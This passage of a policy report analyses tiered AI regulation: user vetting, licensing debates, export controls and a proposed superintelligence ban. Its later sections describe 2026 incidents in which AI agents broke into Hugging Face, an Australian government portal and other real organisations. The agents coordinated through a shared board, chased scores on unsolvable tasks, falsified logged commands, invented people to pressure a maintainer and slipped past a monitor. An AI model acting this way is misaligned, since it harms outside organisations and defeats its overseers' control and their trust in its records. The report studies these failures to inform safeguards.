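| 3: medium | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

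Keeping the tool on a server lowers the requirements by one level. The provider can then see how people use it and stop them from removing its safeguards. Even a simple count of each user's requests can reveal unusual behaviour, and Carter and Butchello suggest further checks on the heaviest users.

A provider might check that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user by verifying an email address or phone number and looking for a link to a relevant institution. To confirm that the person has a reason to use the tool, it might hold a video call or inspect a government identity document, then look for publications or other signs that they work in science. To confirm a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

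These checks come from companies that sell synthetic DNA. When an order resembles part of a dangerous pathogen, the companies often ask for more, such as a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for software tools because they supply only a design, but add that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. So even a scheme centred on users has to consider what the system can access.

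The framework draws on interviews with developers and other experts and on a September 2025 workshop. It reflects what the participants considered workable, but nobody has yet measured how many malicious users the checks would stop.

### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that screening software can compare a new protein with known pathogens, but an unfamiliar design may have no close match, and nobody can reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. They think it is easier to judge whether the user deserves trust, and they model their approach on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

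The proposal has three "tiers", each a layer of checks on individual users. In the first, researchers apply through their university, company or other institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for their purpose. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and demands more of them for riskier tools. People who are on government sanctions lists or have convictions under biological weapons laws can't have access. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them.

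In the second layer, software screens what the tool produces and flags anything that resembles a pathogen. A reviewer then compares the result with the user's declared purpose. A scientist working on an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate something like a viral protein, but someone who claims to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, would have to explain why they generated one. The third layer checks for suspicious patterns over time, and a person must review the case before the host suspends a user.

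The main penalty is losing access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users, so that someone who lost access to one tool couldn't move to another.

Sharing the list makes the penalty a stronger deterrent but also makes mistakes more damaging. If one host wrongly excluded a scientist, others might follow, and the scientist could lose tools their career depends on. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and the time limits for reviews to each host, so there would be no common procedure for correcting the mistake.

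The US Federal Select Agent Program is a precedent for dividing the work between government and institutions. Federal law lists the pathogens and toxins it controls and bars certain people from handling them, while laboratories manage access day to day. Feldman and colleagues suggest that research funders could require institutions to manage access to AI tools in the same way. For the riskiest models, the government might vet researchers itself.

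### A credential that every provider accepts

A security team that wants help from both Anthropic and OpenAI currently needs each company's approval. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, criticises company programmes because their criteria are opaque and approval from one provider doesn't carry over to another. It asks the centre to develop a standard system of credentials for the strongest cyber capabilities. Here, a credential certifies that its holder has passed vetting, which would cover expertise, internal controls and whether others can trace what the holder does, among other criteria.

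A hospital could then apply once and use the credential with any participating provider. A small AI company could rely on it without hiring its own investigators. But a thief could try a stolen credential with every provider, and an applicant who failed the common test would have nowhere else to apply. The comment also proposes monitoring agents while they work, because an agent can depart from its purpose even when its credentials are valid.

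### Insiders and stolen accounts

Rare failures add up in a large programme. If each of Daybreak's 2,000 organisations had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of having an approved account stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 86%. The real risk is unknown, but a provider should plan for an account to be stolen eventually.

With a physical security key, a stolen password is no longer enough to sign in, but the key doesn't stop an employee who misuses an approved account. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a real research job could slowly test the limits of a system while doing legitimate work, and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They expect their scheme to be most useful against lone actors.

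Vetting also checks the user but not how the AI system behaves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the user was OpenAI, so vetting the user would not have prevented the break-in. An agent working for a trusted user still needs limits on what it can access.

### Who decides and who is left out

Checking users costs money, and much of the cost in biology would fall on academic laboratories. A registration form for a low-risk tool is simple to create, but a laboratory with few resources and high staff turnover may struggle to maintain it. A riskier tool needs people who can investigate applicants for as long as it remains available. Small organisations also mentioned hosting costs and legal fees to Carter and Butchello, who recommend that funders pay for shared platforms to take over this work.

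American national laboratories have the computers and staff to run a platform, but foreign scientists may be reluctant to rely on the US government. One expert warned that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

Checks on users also put researchers in poorer countries at a disadvantage, because common signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer, a long list of publications or a large grant, favour established institutions in rich countries. Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria and human judgment in place of purely automatic checks. They also point out that hosting a tool on a provider's server can help scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run it themselves. This is a clear gain for those scientists when the tool is low-risk and has no checks, but they may have the most trouble passing the checks for a high-risk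 tool.

AI companies now help decide which cybersecurity defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. Even the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the country's critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

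OpenAI's guide lists the factors the company considers but not how it weighs them. Users can ask for help if the safeguards block a clearly defensive request, but the guide describes no appeal for rejected applicants. A private company can usually choose its customers, but that changes if a law makes its approval the only way to use an important capability. Such a law could require the company to decide by a deadline, give written reasons and allow review by someone outside the company.

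Government selection raises the same concern. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, the government would choose "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the government to publish its criteria.

### Tools that anyone can download

None of these checks works on an open-weight model, because people can run it without the provider. Feldman and colleagues say their scheme can apply only to tools that are not open source. They suggest that the US could use export controls or conditions on research funding to keep the most capable biological tools on hosted servers.

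Withholding only a model's trained parameters may not be enough. Carter and Butchello explain that a skilled user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. They consider withholding the parameters a useful barrier when training is prohibitively expensive, but it would stop few serious groups when training costs as little as it did for RoseTTAFold.

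Withholding a tool also conflicts with scientific practice. Most journals and many funders require researchers to release data and tools so that others can check their results. As a compromise, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 on its servers and lets people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the parameters.

Later checks may still help when a tool is already public. A DNA supplier can examine both the order and the customer before making the DNA, though Feldman and colleagues warn that a determined buyer could order from another country.

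## Objections to tiers: lighter rules and outright bans

Once anyone can download a capable model, neither a licence nor a check on users can limit who can use its capabilities. Some critics conclude that governments should not decide which models companies may release. Others would ban the most capable systems outright, because they don't trust any set of controls to contain them.

### The case against a licensing body

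Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, he argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* against a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A general-purpose model carries so many kinds of risk that he struggles to imagine one agency assessing them all. He also expects AI companies and anti-AI groups to pressure the agency politically. He thinks the power to refuse a licence for such a basic technology is too much for any one body.

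Ball thinks Mythos shows that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work, and he would turn the transparency rules of California and New York into a national standard. He also wants the government to fund its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier systems for national-security risks. But he wants AI to spread quickly through the economy, and he thinks a licensing agency would hinder that.

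Ball's point about scope works well against licensing every AI model but less well against licensing only a small top tier. An agency that licensed only models with serious cyber or biological skills would need experts in two fields, and Ball already wants CAISI to test for such dangers. His worry about power is harder to answer, because a small top tier would give a few officials power over a few extremely valuable products.

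### Private verification

Ball would rather have a network of private organisations inspect the largest developers to check whether their safeguards match their claims. His early examples are METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. These organisations could also answer officials' questions about national security. No single official could then stop a release, but neither could an inspector that found a serious problem.

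California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a reason to seek certification. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Developers would choose their certifier, so a strict one could lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the risky securities the banks were selling. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lenient certifier, but only with enough technical staff to notice the problem. If nobody noticed, injured people would lose part of their right to sue because of a worthless certificate.

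An Economist editorial that Mint republished prefers industry bodies under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. FINRA, for example, writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them, while a federal agency supervises it. This arrangement keeps technical decisions away from politicians and gives the inspector real power, but it also brings back some of the concentration of power that Ball wants to avoid.

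### Relying on existing law

Some opponents of AI regulation would add no special rules. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, and people can sue a negligent company or the maker of a defective product. These laws don't rely on compute thresholds, so they don't go out of date when training methods change. They also cover both a $10,000 biological tool and a billion-dollar model. Ball agrees with these critics that American computing and the internet developed under light regulation, but he thinks AI is different enough to need more.

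The threat of a lawsuit should make a bank careful with an agent that runs its payroll, because the bank can estimate its possible losses and has the money to pay for them. Liability deters catastrophes much less effectively. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most about a tenth of their losses, and the company has little reason to worry about the rest.

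Criminal law also tends to depend on what a person intended. Tsipursky pointed out in his Common Dreams article that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without human approval or step-by-step direction. Prosecutors might struggle to apply a hacking law written for human intruders to such an attack, although Hugging Face could still have a civil claim. Existing law is therefore a reasonable basis for dealing with everyday harms, but it does little to prevent rare and enormous ones.

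### How long a restriction lasts

The Economist objects mainly to restricting a model permanently. China's best models were only months behind America's in mid-2026, and most were open-weight. One of them, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, already matched the best of the previous American generation. The United States could ban Chinese models, but their makers would still have a huge market at home.

The editorial also argues that a long restriction would do harm even if it worked, because societies adapt more easily to gradual improvements than to sudden ones. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months and regulators hold each one back for a year. The few people with access would be three generations ahead of everyone else, and if regulators then released all the models at once, the public would have to cope with a year of progress in a day.

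These two arguments can't both apply in full, because they depend on opposite assumptions about how soon open-weight models catch up. If they catch up within months, the public never falls far behind and no large jump occurs. If they don't, the jump is a real danger, but the restriction has worked. A government that restricts a model permanently still faces one problem or the other.

Which problem it faces depends on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, the table below projects when an open-weight model would match it. The table also shows how much time defenders would have to spare if they needed three months with Mythos to repair their software.

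| Lag | Projected open-weight match for Mythos | Share of the lag that a 30-day review uses up | Time to spare after three months of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | About a quarter | 1 month |
| 7 months | November 2026 | About a seventh | 4 months |
| 12 months | April 2027 | About a twelfth | 9 months |

The Economist thought Chinese companies might need longer than usual to catch up with Mythos, because they have fewer chips and American companies were making distillation (training rival models on their models' outputs) harder. The magazine expected these obstacles to delay them by months, or a year at most, which is why the table includes a 12-month lag. The dates are projections, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may differ from the overall lag.

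If open-weight models lag restricted ones by four months, a ten-year restriction does little more than a four-month one to stop an attacker who is willing to wait for a free equivalent. Those first months can still be very valuable if defenders use them to repair software. They are less valuable in biology, where defences such as vaccines usually take longer to prepare. A sensible rule would therefore move a model out of the top tier once open-weight models matched its dangerous skills, because the restriction would then mostly burden honest users.

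The lag weakens only controls that depend on scarcity. A bank that runs an open-weight model can still isolate it, limit its credentials and require human approval for large payments. The Economist also accepts temporary tiering, in which a model is evaluated and then released to trusted institutions before everyone else. It says elected leaders should set the acceptable level of risk and leave the technical judgments to specialists.

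### The export controls on Fable

In June 2026 the United States began restricting frontier models without a published rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

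Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. The order came after Amazon researchers found that certain prompts could get past Fable's safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the reported skill was already widely available and the order protected very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test.

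The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on protocols for future models. No other company had these new obligations. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions, according to DW.

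### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models, including the most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the government asked it to limit the release. On 26 June, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The government approved a broad launch in early July.

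The June executive order said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress. The Commerce Department used a separate power, export control. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after Anthropic's experience, any company would treat a White House request as an implicit threat. The think tank worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a rival of a company the president had invested in.

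The free-market James Madison Institute has a similar concern about pre-release vetting. A company can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, so officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Both organisations describe possible rather than proven abuses, but their concerns show why Ball's worry about concentrated power appeals to people who disagree about much else.

The White House showed companies its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The government reviews a model for up to 30 days, during which the company limits its employees' access to it. Open models are exempt, so a Chinese or American open-weight model could reach the public without review even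 if it were as capable as a closed model under restriction.

Officials did not let companies photograph or scan the final text, so people in the industry relied partly on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Companies that weren't at the meeting knew even less. Critics fear that the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share them with allied governments.

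### What a published rule would have changed

A rule could have let the government suspend a model only if a jailbreak gave users a dangerous ability that other available models lacked. The Commerce Department would have had to compare Fable with those models before shutting it down. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Fable would have stayed online. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that begins with this comparison. The scale also covers how many kinds of attack a jailbreak enables, how much work an attacker would have to do and how easily others could discover the technique.

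Advance notice would have helped as well. If Anthropic had known that a suspension could depend on nationality, it could have built a way to verify which users were American and kept serving them. OpenAI might still have had to delay GPT-5.6, but its customers would have known how to qualify as trusted partners and how long the delay could last.

Regulators can publish a rule without revealing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

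A fair process takes longer. The government acted within three days of Fable's release, and that speed would have mattered if the jailbreak had exposed a serious new danger. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the decision and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to overturn the restriction. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. Nobody has yet tried a written version of the top tier, so the American experience is better evidence against unwritten discretion than against tiers.

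### The White House accord

In September 2026 the White House signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum standards for their controls and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

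They will also publish a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security, and coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). This is close to the private verification Ball wanted, but less independent because each company hires its own auditor. The announced milestones include no capability threshold and no penalty for missing a deadline. Auditors could still reveal a great deal if companies let them publish their findings.

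### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think some systems shouldn't exist under any conditions. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and advanced systems would then need approval before deployment. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

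The sponsors cite recent failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover the breach by its agents in July. It also notes that all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that they are racing ahead anyway. Anthropic loosened its pledge in February 2026. The sponsors argue that if companies can't control today's agents and won't keep their promises, they shouldn't build anything more capable.

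The case for banning artificial superintelligence is a serious challenge to tiers because a top tier relies on controls such as isolation and shutdown, which fail if the system can escape or stop people from turning it off. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill specifically targets systems that could subvert shutdown commands. A licence condition can't make such a system safe if the system can get around it. Some AI company employees support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said, speaking for himself, that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him but gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

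The ban's definition of superintelligence is a weak point. In early September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably covers models already on sale. By 23 September, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors were describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Neither version specifies whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

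A ban on development also has to apply before anyone can test the finished model for superhuman abilities. A fixed compute limit, like the one the Future of Life Institute proposes, doesn't depend on such tests.

Other countries might not join a ban. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If American companies paused alone for a year while foreign open-weight developers kept up their pace, America would end up about eight months behind, based on the four-month estimate. The real gap might be smaller, because foreign companies could no longer learn from new American models. Supporters of the ban can reply that the danger of a system doesn't depend on who builds it first, which is why their bill calls for agreements with other countries.

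### What would prove each side wrong

These critics rarely say what would change their minds, but their arguments imply some tests. Ball should reconsider if a licensing body with a narrow remit made prompt decisions on published criteria for several years and treated rival companies alike. He should also reconsider if private inspectors kept finding serious problems and developers released their models anyway. People who trust existing law would have to accept that it had failed if an AI system caused a disaster and the courts could find nobody who was both liable and able to pay.

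The Economist's case against long restrictions depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. If they were still two or three years behind on the most dangerous skills, a restriction could last long enough to prevent a lot of harm. It would weaken the case for licensing if open-weight models matched a restricted model within a few months and serious attacks did not then increase, because the restriction would have imposed a large burden and achieved little.

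Supporters of a ban want evidence that very capable agents can be controlled. They should soften their position if independent testers repeatedly gave such agents realistic chances to escape or resist shutdown, and the safeguards held each time as the agents became more skilled. They could still argue that a superintelligent system might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Opponents of a ban should be more open to one if agents kept escaping well-designed isolation despite repeated improvements, because a top tier that relies on isolation would then offer little protection.

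## Do autonomous agents stay within the access they were given?

A tier based on permissions works only if an agent's permissions are a good guide to what it will access. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no internet connection and was supposed to work alone. The agents could install software packages from a shared server run by OpenAI, which could go online to fetch them. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products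 have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack. Two METR employees wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published its own edition of the same investigation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

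The trouble began during training in May, when an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the server down, and OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the agents' messages. The leaders of that response didn't know agents had been using the server to communicate, and OpenAI soon restarted its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

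By 8 July the agents had a message board again. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. The attackers collected more credentials, gained administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's network and copied a limited amount of private data.

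Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

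### The apparent motive

The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw.

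Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they got the flags. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got the flags, so they could have submitted the ones they already had.

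Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI set the period they covered, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

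The records were also too long for people to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that every important redaction was mentioned.

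In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases found were small experiments, but they matter for regulation because nearly every proposed tier relies on logs, which an operator has to keep where the agent can't alter them.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal capability test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's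 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models.

The agent read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In September the government was still investigating whether three other agencies had been affected.

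OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for another nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

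This case complicates any rule that ranks permission to read below permission to write. Such a rule would place an agent that looks up public statistics near the bottom, but this one ended up writing to a government server.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In every case the model had to find a hidden flag and was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

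Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

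Anthropic first described the July cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, blaming the set-up more than the models' behaviour, but it has since retreated from that view. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

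### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The agents were told to break into a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

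In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

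None of these agents tried to break out of its sandbox. They stayed within their technical permissions but still did things nobody had authorised, because the internet access that lets an agent download a tool also lets it deceive a stranger.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Granted access | Access obtained | Human direction | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Packages from an internal server | The internet, other agents, Hugging Face's servers, an OpenAI research cluster | Solve cyber tasks through a specified flaw | Stolen credentials and limited private data |
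| Medicare portal | Apparently public websites | Non-public files on a government server | Research medical spending | No known access to patients' records |
| Anthropic's tests | A simulation with no internet | The internet and several organisations' systems | Find a flag, with no limits on where to look | Data copied, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems |
| AISI's tests | The internet, for downloading tools | Nothing further, but agents used the internet against real people | Break into a simulated network | None found |

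Nobody directed the agents to attack outsiders in any of these cases, but all except the Medicare agent had been told to break into something. The access the agents could get also depended on more than their skill. At Hugging Face the agents needed to exploit several unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's models used access that people had left open and then basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

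The incidents prove that agents can go beyond the access they were given, but they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic's first review found about one such run in 23,500, while AISI's rate was about one in 12. The two rates can't be meaningfully averaged because the tests used different models, tasks and network settings. Results also varied widely between models within AISI's test, where nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by five other models. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

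Most of the cases also come from cyber tests with reduced safeguards, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary use. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. Anthropic says the cyber filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. This is encouraging for the two companies' customers but offers little reassurance about open-weight models, whose users can leave such safeguards off.

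There may be other incidents that nobody has noticed. Neither Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the break-ins themselves. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That suggests serious cases are rare in its own records, although the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concluded after the July disclosures that two companies' reports don't establish an industry pattern but show that the risk is real.

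### Should obtainable access set the tier?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly capable, and OpenAI meant to confine them to a closed environment. That intended confinement would put them in the middle tier of the earlier capability and access grid, but they belonged in the top tier because of what they could actually reach.

Setting tiers by obtainable access is difficult because nobody can list in advance everything an agent could reach. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws it didn't know about. Once an agent is online, its obtainable access also depends on how well strangers protect their computers. Taken literally, the rule would put every skilled agent with an internet connection in the top tier, whether it booked flights or ran a power grid, so access would hardly affect the tier.

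For models above a certain capability, a regulator could presume that an agent can reach anything its environment connects to, including shared servers, unless the operator shows otherwise. The operator could do so by checking from inside the sandbox that outside connections fail, and by having an equally capable model try to get out under close supervision. The first check would have exposed Anthropic's open connection before the tests began. Neither check can rule out an unknown flaw, so the operator would still need to monitor the agent.

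The presumption is a small burden when an agent needs no outside connection. It is less useful for agents that must be online to work, like the one that researched Australian medical spending. For those, the regulator could ask how the operator limits what the agent can do online, such as by restricting it to approved sites or allowing it to send only ordinary page requests.

### When agents share what they find

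OpenAI's agents each started with the same narrow permission to install packages, and they became dangerous largely because they shared what they found. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a working credential. On average, about one agent gets access. If the agents can share, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a credential, which all 1,200 can then use, so the average rises to about 840.

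Agents on the board shared work as well as credentials. One agent that was running out of computing budget gave its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget left. The second agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some of those then recruited agents near the end of their budgets for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. METR believes the group reached results that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

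The ARC scoring scheme classifies such a group by its highest-scoring member, which would miss this danger. A better rule would add up everything the members can reach, and count agents as a group whenever they can write to the same service, even if nobody meant them to cooperate. Some groups could then become very large, so operators would have a reason to give agents separate servers. Separate servers would also have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder.

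When an agent delegates a task to a helper, the helper should get no more authority than the first agent had, and usually less. The "GO" message shows how this can fail, because the agent that sent it had no authority over Hugging Face to pass on. Where a tier requires human approval, the system has to check that a person gave it.

### Use before release

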